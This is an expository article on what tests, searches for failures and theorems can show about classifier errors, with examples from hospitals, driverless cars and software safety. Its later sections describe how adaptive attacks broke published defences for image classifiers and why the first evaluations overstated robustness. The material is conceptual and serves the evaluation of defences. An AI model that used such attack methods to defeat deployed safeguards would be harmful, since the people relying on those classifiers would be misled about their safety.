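# Provable guarantees and heuristic robustness claims for learning algorithms in high-stakes use

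## Learning from examples, and three kinds of evidence about errors

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm takes examples with known answers, called labels, and produces a rule for answering new cases. A rule that chooses between two labels is a binary classifier. Doctors use such classifiers to find disease in medical scans, and online platforms use them to block forbidden images. All classifiers make errors, and anyone deciding whether to rely on one needs evidence about how many it makes. That evidence can come from tests on cases with known answers, from searches for ways to make the classifier fail, or from theorems about the algorithm that produced it.

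### Two hospitals

Stavropoulos's *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift* illustrates the problem with two hospitals. Hospital A has patients' records and the outcomes of their treatment. Hospital B has only records, and its doctors must choose treatments based on what happened at A. For simplicity, we consider a single treatment, and the label is whether it helped.

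The training distribution, P, determines how likely each kind of patient is to appear in A's records. The test distribution, Q, does the same for B. Nobody can observe P or Q directly. The learner has labelled records from P and, at best, unlabelled records from Q.

Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. Shifts are common because developers may train a model on carefully curated data and then use it on a very different population (Stavropoulos, 2026, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*). *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) cites several studies in which models for detecting skin cancer or pneumonia did badly on new data, often because of a shift. In UC San Diego's *Learning Beyond the Data*, Klivans also describes shift as a major barrier to predicting disease across patient populations.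 Sometimes the new inputs did not exist at training time. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that a system trained on lung scans taken before 2019 may miss the abnormalities of COVID-19.

Covariate shift is the milder case in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct labelling rule stays the same. For the two hospitals, this means patients with identical records would respond identically to the treatment in either place. That assumption can fail if B's surgeons have less practice or the records leave out something that matters. The same record then needs different labels at A and B. Goldwasser and colleagues give a legal example, in which the correct rule for recognising illegal images stays the same only as long as the law does.

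### Rules and how rich a class of them is

A learner that may choose any rule can choose one that only memorizes its training data. Such a rule could store A's records, repeat the stored outcome for any patient it finds there, and predict "no benefit" for everyone else. It would make no errors on the training data but would be useless for new patients. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains overfitting with a similar rule, which fits the sample perfectly and is wrong half the time on new data.

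The usual remedy is to fix a concept class, a set of labelling rules from which the learner must choose, before looking at the data. The standard simple class is halfspaces. A halfspace multiplies each measurement in a record by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts benefit if the sum reaches a threshold. With two measurements, patients are points on a plane and the rule is a straight line with one label on each side. With 20 measurements, the rule is a flat boundary in 20-dimensional space. An empirical risk minimizer (ERM) returns the rule in the class with the fewest errors on the labelled data.

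In the realizable setting, some rule in the class labels every example correctly. The agnostic setting drops that assumption, and the learner aims to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class. Realizability is a strong assumption in medicine. A detailed scan may well determine whether an abnormality is present, as Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, but the rule that leads from scan to answer may be far too complex to belong to the chosen class.

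The number of examples needed to learn a class of rules depends on its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of patients if, for every possible way of labelling them, some rule in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, rules of the form "benefit below this cut-off" on a single measurement have VC dimension 1. They shatter any one patient but no pair, because no cut-off predicts benefit for the patient with the higher measurement and no benefit for the other. Halfspaces on 20 measurements have VC dimension 21, one more than the number of measurements. If a class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite and no algorithm can learn it with a classical guarantee, because the outcomes of half the patients in a shattered set carry no information about the other half.

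Learning also takes computing time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, and in exponential time if each unit added to the size multiplies the running time by a fixed factor. If the number of measurements, k, rises from 20 to 40, an algorithm that takes k² steps goes from 400 steps to 1,600, while one that takes 2^k steps goes from about a million to about a trillion.

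### The classical guarantee

The classical theory goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in the 1970s and to Leslie Valiant, who introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. "Approximately correct" means the learned rule has an error rate of at most ε. "Probably" means this happens with probability at least 1 − δ, because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner. The guarantee must hold for every distribution P and, in the realizable case, for every rule in the class that could be the true one.

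A rule with a single cut-off shows how the proof works. Suppose the treatment helps exactly those patients whose level of some blood marker is below an unknown value. A's records show benefit up to level 40 and none from 42 upwards, so an ERM may put its cut-off anywhere in between. Let two ranges of levels, one just below the true value and one just above it, each contain a share ε of A's patients. If the records include at least one patient from each range, the learned cut-off falls within these ranges, so the rule errs on at most ε of A's patients. One record misses a given range with probability 1 − ε, so all n records miss it with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance that the records miss at least one of the two ranges is therefore at most 2e^(−εn). For an error of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, 530 records are enough.

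The argument uses the share ε both as the chance that a training record falls in the stretch and as the fraction of future patients whom the rule may get wrong. These are the same number only if the training records and the future patients come from the same source, which is not guaranteed at hospital B. If most of B's patients have marker levels between 40 and 42, the learned cut-off may be wrong for most of them. More records from A would narrow this gap, but many of B's patients could still fall within it.

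The same step carries the proof for richer classes. A rule with an error rate above ε has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^n of fitting all n records, and the remaining task is to add up such chances over the rules in the class. Infinitely many rules would seem to make that hopeless. But on n patients a class of VC dimension d can produce at most about (en/d)^d different labellings, where e is 2.718, and for large n that is far fewer than the 2^n conceivable ones. In the realizable case the error then comes out at about d/n, up to logarithms. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, quotes a version with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits all n records has an error rate of at most

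(2/n) × (d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

For halfspaces on 20 measurements, d = 21. With 10,000 records from A and δ = 0.01, the first term in the brackets is 21 × 11.3, or about 238, the second is 7.6, and the bound is 4.9 per cent. The constants and the logarithm make the bound 23 times as large as d/n, which is 0.21 per cent. Ten times as many records would reduce the bound to 0.63 per cent. Greater confidence raises the bound only slightly, from 4.9 to 5.2 per cent when δ falls from one in a hundred to one in a million.

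Hanneke proved that an algorithm can avoid the logarithm by taking a majority vote among rules trained on overlapping parts of the data. The amount of data it needs matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor. However, the constant in the proof is 1,800, and at 10,000 records the new formula gives an upper bound of more than 5 on the error rate. Since no error rate can exceed 1, hospital A cannot use this guarantee.

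Learning is slower without realizability. The learned rule's excess error over the best rule in the class shrinks like √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many records. Ben-David and colleagues cite a 2014 result showing that this slower rate persists even when every patient has one definite correct label, for any class in which rules can differ on unboundedly many inputs. Halfspaces are such a class.

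Newer guarantees often also assume that calibration data and data in use come from the same source. *Available Guardrails* (2026) certifies classifiers that may decline to answer, but only for the distribution that supplied the certification data. On a benchmark of user requests, the precision of an outdated policy fell to 0.753 when 30 per cent of the requests lay outside its scope. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for machine-written medical summaries, makes the same assumption. Its developers deliberately broke that assumption by taking thresholds for catching omissions from one dataset and applying them to another. The violation rate stayed within the 15 per cent limit in 19 of 20 transfers and reached 15.5 per cent in the other. So a system may or may not hold up outside the assumptions of its theorem, and the theorem can't be used to predict which.

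### Three sentences about hospital B

Suppose A's researchers offer B a classifier, along with one sentence about its errors.

"It made few errors on the cases we tried" is a test result, and its relevance to B depends on where the cases came from. If they were A's patients, the result is evidence about P. If they were patients whom B's own doctors had followed up, it is evidence about Q as it was at the time. Even then, a modest number of cases cannot rule out a rare error.

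A heuristic robustness claim is a report that researchers looked for failures in particular ways and found none. They might have added noise to the records, tried the classifier on age groups absent from its training data, or asked a colleague to construct misleading cases. Such a search has an advantage over testing on A's patients alone, because it can reach situations that an ordinary sample from A would almost never contain. But its value depends on the searchers' imagination and effort, and finding no failures doesn't rule out kinds that nobody thought to look for.

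A provable guarantee has the form "for every test distribution that meets these conditions, errors are at most ε", usually with a small probability δ of failure. It covers patients whom nobody has examined, which no list of trials can do, but its usefulness depends on whether the conditions hold. The classical theorem requires Q to equal P, so it is of almost no use at hospital B. Other theorems allow any mix of patients at B but let the learner refuse to predict. Goldwasser and colleagues let it abstain on single patients, and Klivans and colleagues let it reject the test data as a whole. In their basic versions, these results still require a single labelling rule in the concept class to be correct for both hospitals.

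A theorem is therefore not automatically better evidence than a test. Follow-up results for 200 of B's own patients may be more useful to its doctors than a correct proof whose conditions B does not meet.

### When an average is not enough

An error rate is a sensible basis for a decision when errors are minor and someone can correct them. If the treatment is a skin cream and the classifier errs on 5 per cent of patients, about 50 of every 1,000 patients at B get the wrong advice. Their doctors see no improvement and prescribe something else. If the treatment is an irreversible operation, or a drug that kills the patients it does not suit, the same 5 per cent of errors can cause permanent injury or death, and good results for the other 950 do not make up for that. The rate counts every wrong answer equally, whether it delays recovery by a week or kills the patient.

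When even one error is too many, the relevant measure is the chance of making no errors over the whole period of use. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of making no errors on 1,000 patients whose cases are independent is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. To raise it to 99 per cent, B would need an error rate of about 1 in 100,000. For halfspaces on 20 measurements, the classical bound falls to that rate only with just over 100 million records from A, and it applies only if B's patients come from the same source as A's.

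## What testing can show when one error is catastrophic

Before testing a system, its users have to decide how often it may fail. Hospital B needed an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 for an irreversible operation, which would give it a 99 per cent chance of completing 1,000 treatments without an error. Its doctors can then work out how many trials they would need to show that a classifier meets this limit.

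### The rule of three

Suppose the classifier errs on an unknown share p of B's patients. The doctors pick n patients at random, apply the classifier to each, and follow up to check whether it was right. If the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is 3/n or more, this chance is at most e^(−3), or just under 5 per cent. Doctors who find no errors in n trials can therefore rule out error rates above 3/n, and this procedure wrongly rules out the true rate at most one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

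If the classifier is right about all 200 patients in a test, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is 1.5 per cent. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, the doctors need to test it on 300,000 patients without an error. If it makes one error, they need about 474,000 patients, because an error rate somewhat above 1 in 100,000 would still have a fair chance of producing only one error in 300,000.

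To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system has a 99 per cent chance of getting through a period of use without a failure, testers need about 300 such periods without one. If the period covers 1,000 patients, they need to test the system on about 300,000 patients without a failure.

### One failure in a billion hours

For a machine that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of patients. Showing that it fails no more than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take about 340 years.

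*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. This limit is less extreme than it sounds, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets it has about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The rule exempted software faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought the exemption unreasonable, but they concluded that nobody could demonstrate such a low failure rate for complex software.

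In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined ways to shorten the wait. Testers can run a program until it fails, repair the fault, run it again, and extrapolate the trend with a reliability growth model. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, with ten inputs a second. Testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that limit, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

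Redundancy can make a system more reliable, but the gain depends on whether its programs err independently. In one design, three teams write separate programs for the same task, and the system follows the majority. If each program errs on one input in a million and the errors are independent, at least two err together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint errors were much more common than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an error by one version makes an error by another more likely. Testers also can't confirm independence when failures must be very rare. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and testers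 who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run a case in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same limit drops to 1.3 years. Many classifiers also make a few important decisions a day and can process stored cases quickly, so their testing is limited by the supply of cases with known answers. A hospital can run a million old scans through a classifier in an afternoon, but it can count the errors only if someone has established what each scan shows.

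*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, even though it says such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check that figure with 30,000 demands, and the rest of the plant has to provide the remaining safety.

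### Driverless miles

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of a learned system that can kill people. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show how safe they are compared with American human drivers. The values in the third column of the table come from the rule of three. The last column gives the distance needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cars are 20 per cent better than human drivers.

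| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to match it | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have taken 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving before selling them.

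The Google project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance. Its cars had about 3, which is 95 per cent fewer. They had about 180 crashes with any reported injury, 82 per cent fewer than the estimate of about 1,020 for human drivers. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

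An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar result with less data, about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers excluded incidents that a human driver would not normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

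Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the distance that the rule of three requires. The crash totals also include kinds of crash for which the evidence is still inconclusive. Among crashes in which an airbag deployed, there were 12 collisions at intersections, compared with an expected 241. There were 9 head-on collisions, compared with an expected 13, and that difference could be due to chance.

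All these figures come from particular roads. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities get little or no snow, so it has almost no mileage relevant to a Waymo car on a freeway in a snowstorm. Freeways account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also points out that the cars often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployment also fell by 82 per cent.

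The cars also change. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 reported Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, under three software versions, and estimates that the cars drove 116 million miles. That is an average of 39 million miles per version. Even with no deaths, that distance would rule out only rates above about 7.7 deaths per 100 million miles, seven times the human rate. Waymo pools data from its releases, and says that smaller portions would have less statistical power and that studies of automatic emergency braking pool different manufacturers' systems. Pooling is a sensible way to measure what the fleet has done so far, but using the result as evidence about next month's release assumes that the update makes nothing worse.

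The same difficulty is greater with language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists the parts of the system under test: the model's weights, its standing instructions, the way it selects words, the documents it retrieves, and the filters and routing around it. A provider can change any of these overnight, and each change can invalidate part of an earlier assessment.

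### Good results at one hospital, poor results at another

The rule of three assumes that test cases and future cases come from the same source. Suppose researchers at hospital A test a classifier on 3,000 fresh patients and find no errors, which gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the error rate. But the classifier is wrong about every patient with an artificial heart valve. If 1 in 2,000 patients at A has such a valve, there is a 22 per cent chance that the test included none of them. The bound is still correct for A, where the true error rate is 0.05 per cent. If hospital B is a heart centre where one in five patients has such a valve, however, the error rate there is at least 20 per cent. A longer test at A would eventually reveal the problem with heart valves, but not a problem with patients whom A does not admit.

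Two of the medical studies that Klivans and colleagues cite measured such drops in practice. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. They trained a neural network on images from two, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. On new images from the same two, it ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without in 93 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On images from the third, Indiana University, it did so in 82 per cent.

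The network could apparently tell where an image came from. A similar network identified the source of more than 99.9 per cent of the images. Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of Mount Sinai's images but only about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health, so a program that looked only at the source would have scored about 86 per cent on the combined test. Knowing the source did not help with images from Indiana. The original test correctly measured performance on its own two sources, but a doctor elsewhere could not have learned from the score that the network might do worse there.

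*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) examined a commercial warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use at hundreds of hospitals. The developer had reported scores of 76 to 83 per cent on a measure of how well the system ranks patients by risk. Over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, it scored 63 per cent on the same measure. The system missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, although it raised an alarm in 18 per cent of all stays. Part of the gap in scores may come from different definitions of sepsis, but a doctor relying on the developer's figures would have been badly misinformed either way.

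A system can still perform well in a new place. Waymo's cars kept their advantage over human drivers in most cities, but its size varied. In the insurance institute's data, the cars had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The usual remedy is to test again at each new site, using cases whose answers the site's own staff have established.

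### Where a test beats a theorem

When the distribution stays the same, testing a finished rule takes far fewer examples than the classical theorem needs for the same error bound. The theorem gave hospital A a bound of 4.9 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence, for a halfspace that fits 10,000 records. The hospital's researchers could get the same bound by testing the rule on 94 new patients and finding no errors. With no errors in 10,000 new patients, the bound would be 0.046 per cent, about a hundred times lower. Bounding the error rate at 1 in 100,000 would take about 460,000 error-free test cases, compared with just over 100 million records under the theorem.

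The difference arises because the theorem covers every rule in the class that might fit the data, including the worst, while the test concerns one rule that already exists. The calculation for the test does not use the number of measurements or the VC dimension. Testers do not need to assume that the correct labelling rule is a halfspace, or that any simple rule exists. They also test the real system, including the software that prepares the records, which a proof about the learning algorithm does not cover. However, A can use the theorem to work out how many records will suffice before anyone collects them, whereas a test may only show that the finished rule is bad.

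The test cases must be fresh. If researchers try 1,000 classifiers on the same cases and keep one that made no errors, it may just have been lucky. To allow for that, they must replace the bound of 3/n with 9.9/n, because the 5 per cent risk that a bound fails is now split among 1,000 classifiers. This only about triples the bound. Repeated tuning against the same cases does more damage, because each new classifier then depends on the earlier results.

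None of this helps when B has records but no outcomes. Klivans and colleagues note that fresh labelled samples make it trivial to check a rule when the distribution is unchanged and some rule in the class is perfect. They also note that no such check exists for a learner that sees only unlabelled test data. B could obtain outcomes by trying the classifier's advice on patients, but when an error can kill, doing so exposes patients to the risk the test was meant to prevent. Doctors can reduce the danger by continuing to make the decisions themselves and recording what the classifier would have advised. They will then learn how treated patients fared, but often not how those patients would have fared without treatment.

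### Using prior knowledge to need fewer trials

Testers usually have some prior knowledge of a system, since they may have inspected the design, simulated it, or seen similar systems work for years. Bayesian statistics lets them include this knowledge by expressing their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updating it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, which a classical 95 per cent confidence level does not.

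Littlewood and Strigini showed how little failure-free testing helps an assessor who starts with no knowledge of a system's reliability. After t₀ hours without a failure, this assessor should put the probability that the next t hours will also be failure-free at t₀/(t₀ + t). The odds are therefore even that the system will run for as long again, so even odds on a billion more hours require a billion hours of testing without a failure. An assessor who wants even odds on a million hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must already believe before the test that the system is nearly that reliable.

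A full prior is also hard to justify, and with few or no failures in the data the answer depends heavily on its shape. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the assessor for much less. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious engineering goal ε, along with a floor below which no real vehicle could go. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the most pessimistic answer. When there are no failures, that prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit p. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the car meets the limit is then at least

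θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Suppose the limit is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95 per cent sure that it meets the limit. One who is 50 per cent sure needs 273 million, almost the same as under the rule of three, and one who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million. An assessor who starts out 95 per cent sure needs no miles, so the argument then depends entirely on the source of that confidence.

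Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional means. They accept that nobody can yet prove the design of the learned parts correct. Confidence could also come from a developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n attempts, an assessor who knows nothing else should give the next attempt a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. Ten successes give 92 per cent, enough for the 69 million miles. But the calculation counts an earlier system as a success only if it really met the goal, which would take billions of miles to establish, and it assumes that the new system resembles the earlier ten in every way that matters.

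Evidence from one software version could also serve as prior knowledge about the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that count miles driven before an update, assuming that the update is an improvement, and staged deployment, in which a small fleet provides the evidence for deploying a larger one. Both could save a great deal of testing, but Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which a late repair was eventually as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) also points out that the more data an assessor carries over from the old system, the longer the new system's failures take to correct a mistaken estimate.

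## Heuristic robustness claims and how they fail

Heuristic robustness claims are based on searches for inputs that make a classifier fail. Most evidence about how reliable these claims are comes from image classification, where researchers have been re-testing each other's methods for about a decade.

### How researchers arrive at a claim

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err. An altered photograph usually looks the same as the original to a person. Developers have tried many defences. In adversarial training, they train the classifier on altered images until it labels them correctly. Other defences reject unusual inputs, combine several classifiers into an ensemble, or accept an answer only when the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold.

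To test a defence, developers first limit how much an image may change. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the usual limit, written 8/255, lets each value change by at most 8. The developers then run known attacks, programs that search within the limit for a version of each image the classifier gets wrong. Most attacks calculate which small changes would make the right answer less likely, apply them, and repeat. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still labels correctly.

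The measured figure is only an upper bound on the true one. Let f be the classifier, y the correct label of an image x, and B(x) the set of all permitted versions of x. The true robust accuracy is the share of images for which

f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x).

An attack checks only some of these versions. If it misses all the ones that the classifier gets wrong, the image counts as safe when it is not. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so B(x) contains up to 17^3072 versions, or about 10^3780, and even a thorough attack tries only several thousand of them.

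Unlike an error-free test on random patients, a search that finds no failure gives no upper bound on the error rate, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. Any failures it does find are real, so they give a lower bound on the error rate under attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack refutes a defence, while its developers have to show that no attack can succeed.

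### Re-testing published defences

Some of the early re-tests concerned detectors, which try to recognise altered images instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. They first attacked the classifier as if unaware of the detector, and six of the ten detectors already did much worse than expected. They then designed an attack for each detector with full knowledge of how it worked. Five detectors gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector had recognised 98.5 per cent of altered images of handwritten digits, but the attack designed for it succeeded every time, with alterations only 10 per cent larger than before.

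Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2018. The developers had argued, but not proved, that each defence could withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven seemed strong because they had a side effect that made the usual attacks' calculations useless. Using attacks that avoided this problem, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

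Developers responded by testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 of the newer defences from leading conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas, and reported on every one they had chosen. All 13 failed, and most added no robustness. The 13 were not a random sample. If they had been, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 79 per cent of similar defences would also fail. The attackers were unusually skilled, but they needed only published techniques.

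*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that runs without being adjusted for each classifier, and applied it to 49 classifiers from recent papers. All but one had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. Thirteen fell short by more than 10 percentage points, eight of them by more than 30.

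Such failures continued after 2020. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-tested a method that combines the outputs of several layers of a network, each processing noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. The method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62 to 11 per cent. Re-tests also need checking, since an earlier version of the 2024 paper had a bug that made the alterations ten times larger than the limit allowed.

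The table shows four defences on CIFAR-10, all at a limit of about 8/255.

| Defence | Robust accuracy as reported | After re-test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser coding of pixel values, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Cleaning each image with a generative model | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Ensemble of layers and resolutions | 62% | 11% | Zhang and colleagues |
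| Adversarial training alone | 47% | 44% | Croce and Hein |

The first defence included adversarial training but did worse than adversarial training alone. Its developers had trained it against a weak attack, and it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

### Why the first evaluations misled

In most of these cases the attack did not suit the defence. A typical attack must calculate how each small change to an image affects the classifier's answer. Some defences add randomness, round off pixel values, or pass the image through many steps, so that this calculation no longer shows which changes would cause an error. Altered images that fool the classifier still exist, but the attack can't find them.

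Adaptive tests failed for less obvious reasons. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without considering how to adapt it to their own. Other attacks optimised an objective that did not quite match misclassification, so even a perfect search could have missed errors. No single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

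Robustness tests can also mislead because of ordinary mistakes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets among the reasons why these tests give a false sense of security.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple check for weak robustness tests. The check slightly modifies a defended classifier so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example, then runs the attack from the original evaluation. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this check, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed it. If an attack misses adversarial examples that are known to exist, its failure to find any in the original classifier is poor evidence that there are none.

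### Robustness benchmarks in 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every classifier with AutoAttack. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, to discourage developers from tuning their defences to AutoAttack. According to the RobustBench website, a standard test can accurately estimate the robustness of most classifiers, provided the leaderboard restricts which kinds may enter.

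*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard held 186 models in four categories by July 2026. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28 per cent under attack at the 8/255 limit. It therefore gives a wrong label for at least 24.7 per cent of images under attack. On ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the 30 models average 73 per cent on unaltered images and 47 per cent under attack, although the limit there is half as large.

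People classify attacked images much more accurately than models do. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* estimated in 2024 that people label about 90 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. In the other 10 per cent, the attack has changed the image so much that the original label no longer fits. The same study calculated that matching human performance just by training larger models on more data would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. It concluded that progress depends on better methods.

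Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs. The best undefended classifier gets 99.5 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right, so the most robust model makes nearly 13 times as many errors on these images. Part of the gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average drop in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points instead of 12. A hospital that expects no attackers might reasonably prefer the ordinary classifier.

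Average accuracy also hides the worst cases. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90 per cent gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. These images matter most if an attacker can find one error and repeat it.

AutoAttack can miss weaknesses in some defences. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) reports that standard attacks like it severely overestimate the robustness of a newer family of defences, which add extra labels to absorb the attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes re-evaluations that found exaggerated gains for defences that clean images with a generative model before classification. A good score is therefore weaker evidence for an unusual design than for a conventional one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds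 the same cycle of broken defences in current models that handle both language and images, and concludes that no method yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Even without an adversary, some patients at Hospital B may be unlike any patient at Hospital A. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag inputs from such patients so that a doctor can take over. It scores each input and accepts it if the score reaches a threshold t.

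One common score is the classifier's confidence. A neural network usually converts its output into probabilities p₁, …, p_K for the K labels it knows, and the detector accepts an input x if

max_k p_k(x) ≥ t.

Another detector uses distance. Before choosing a label, the network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. The detector measures how far these features are from the average for the nearest known class, and rejects the image if they are too far.

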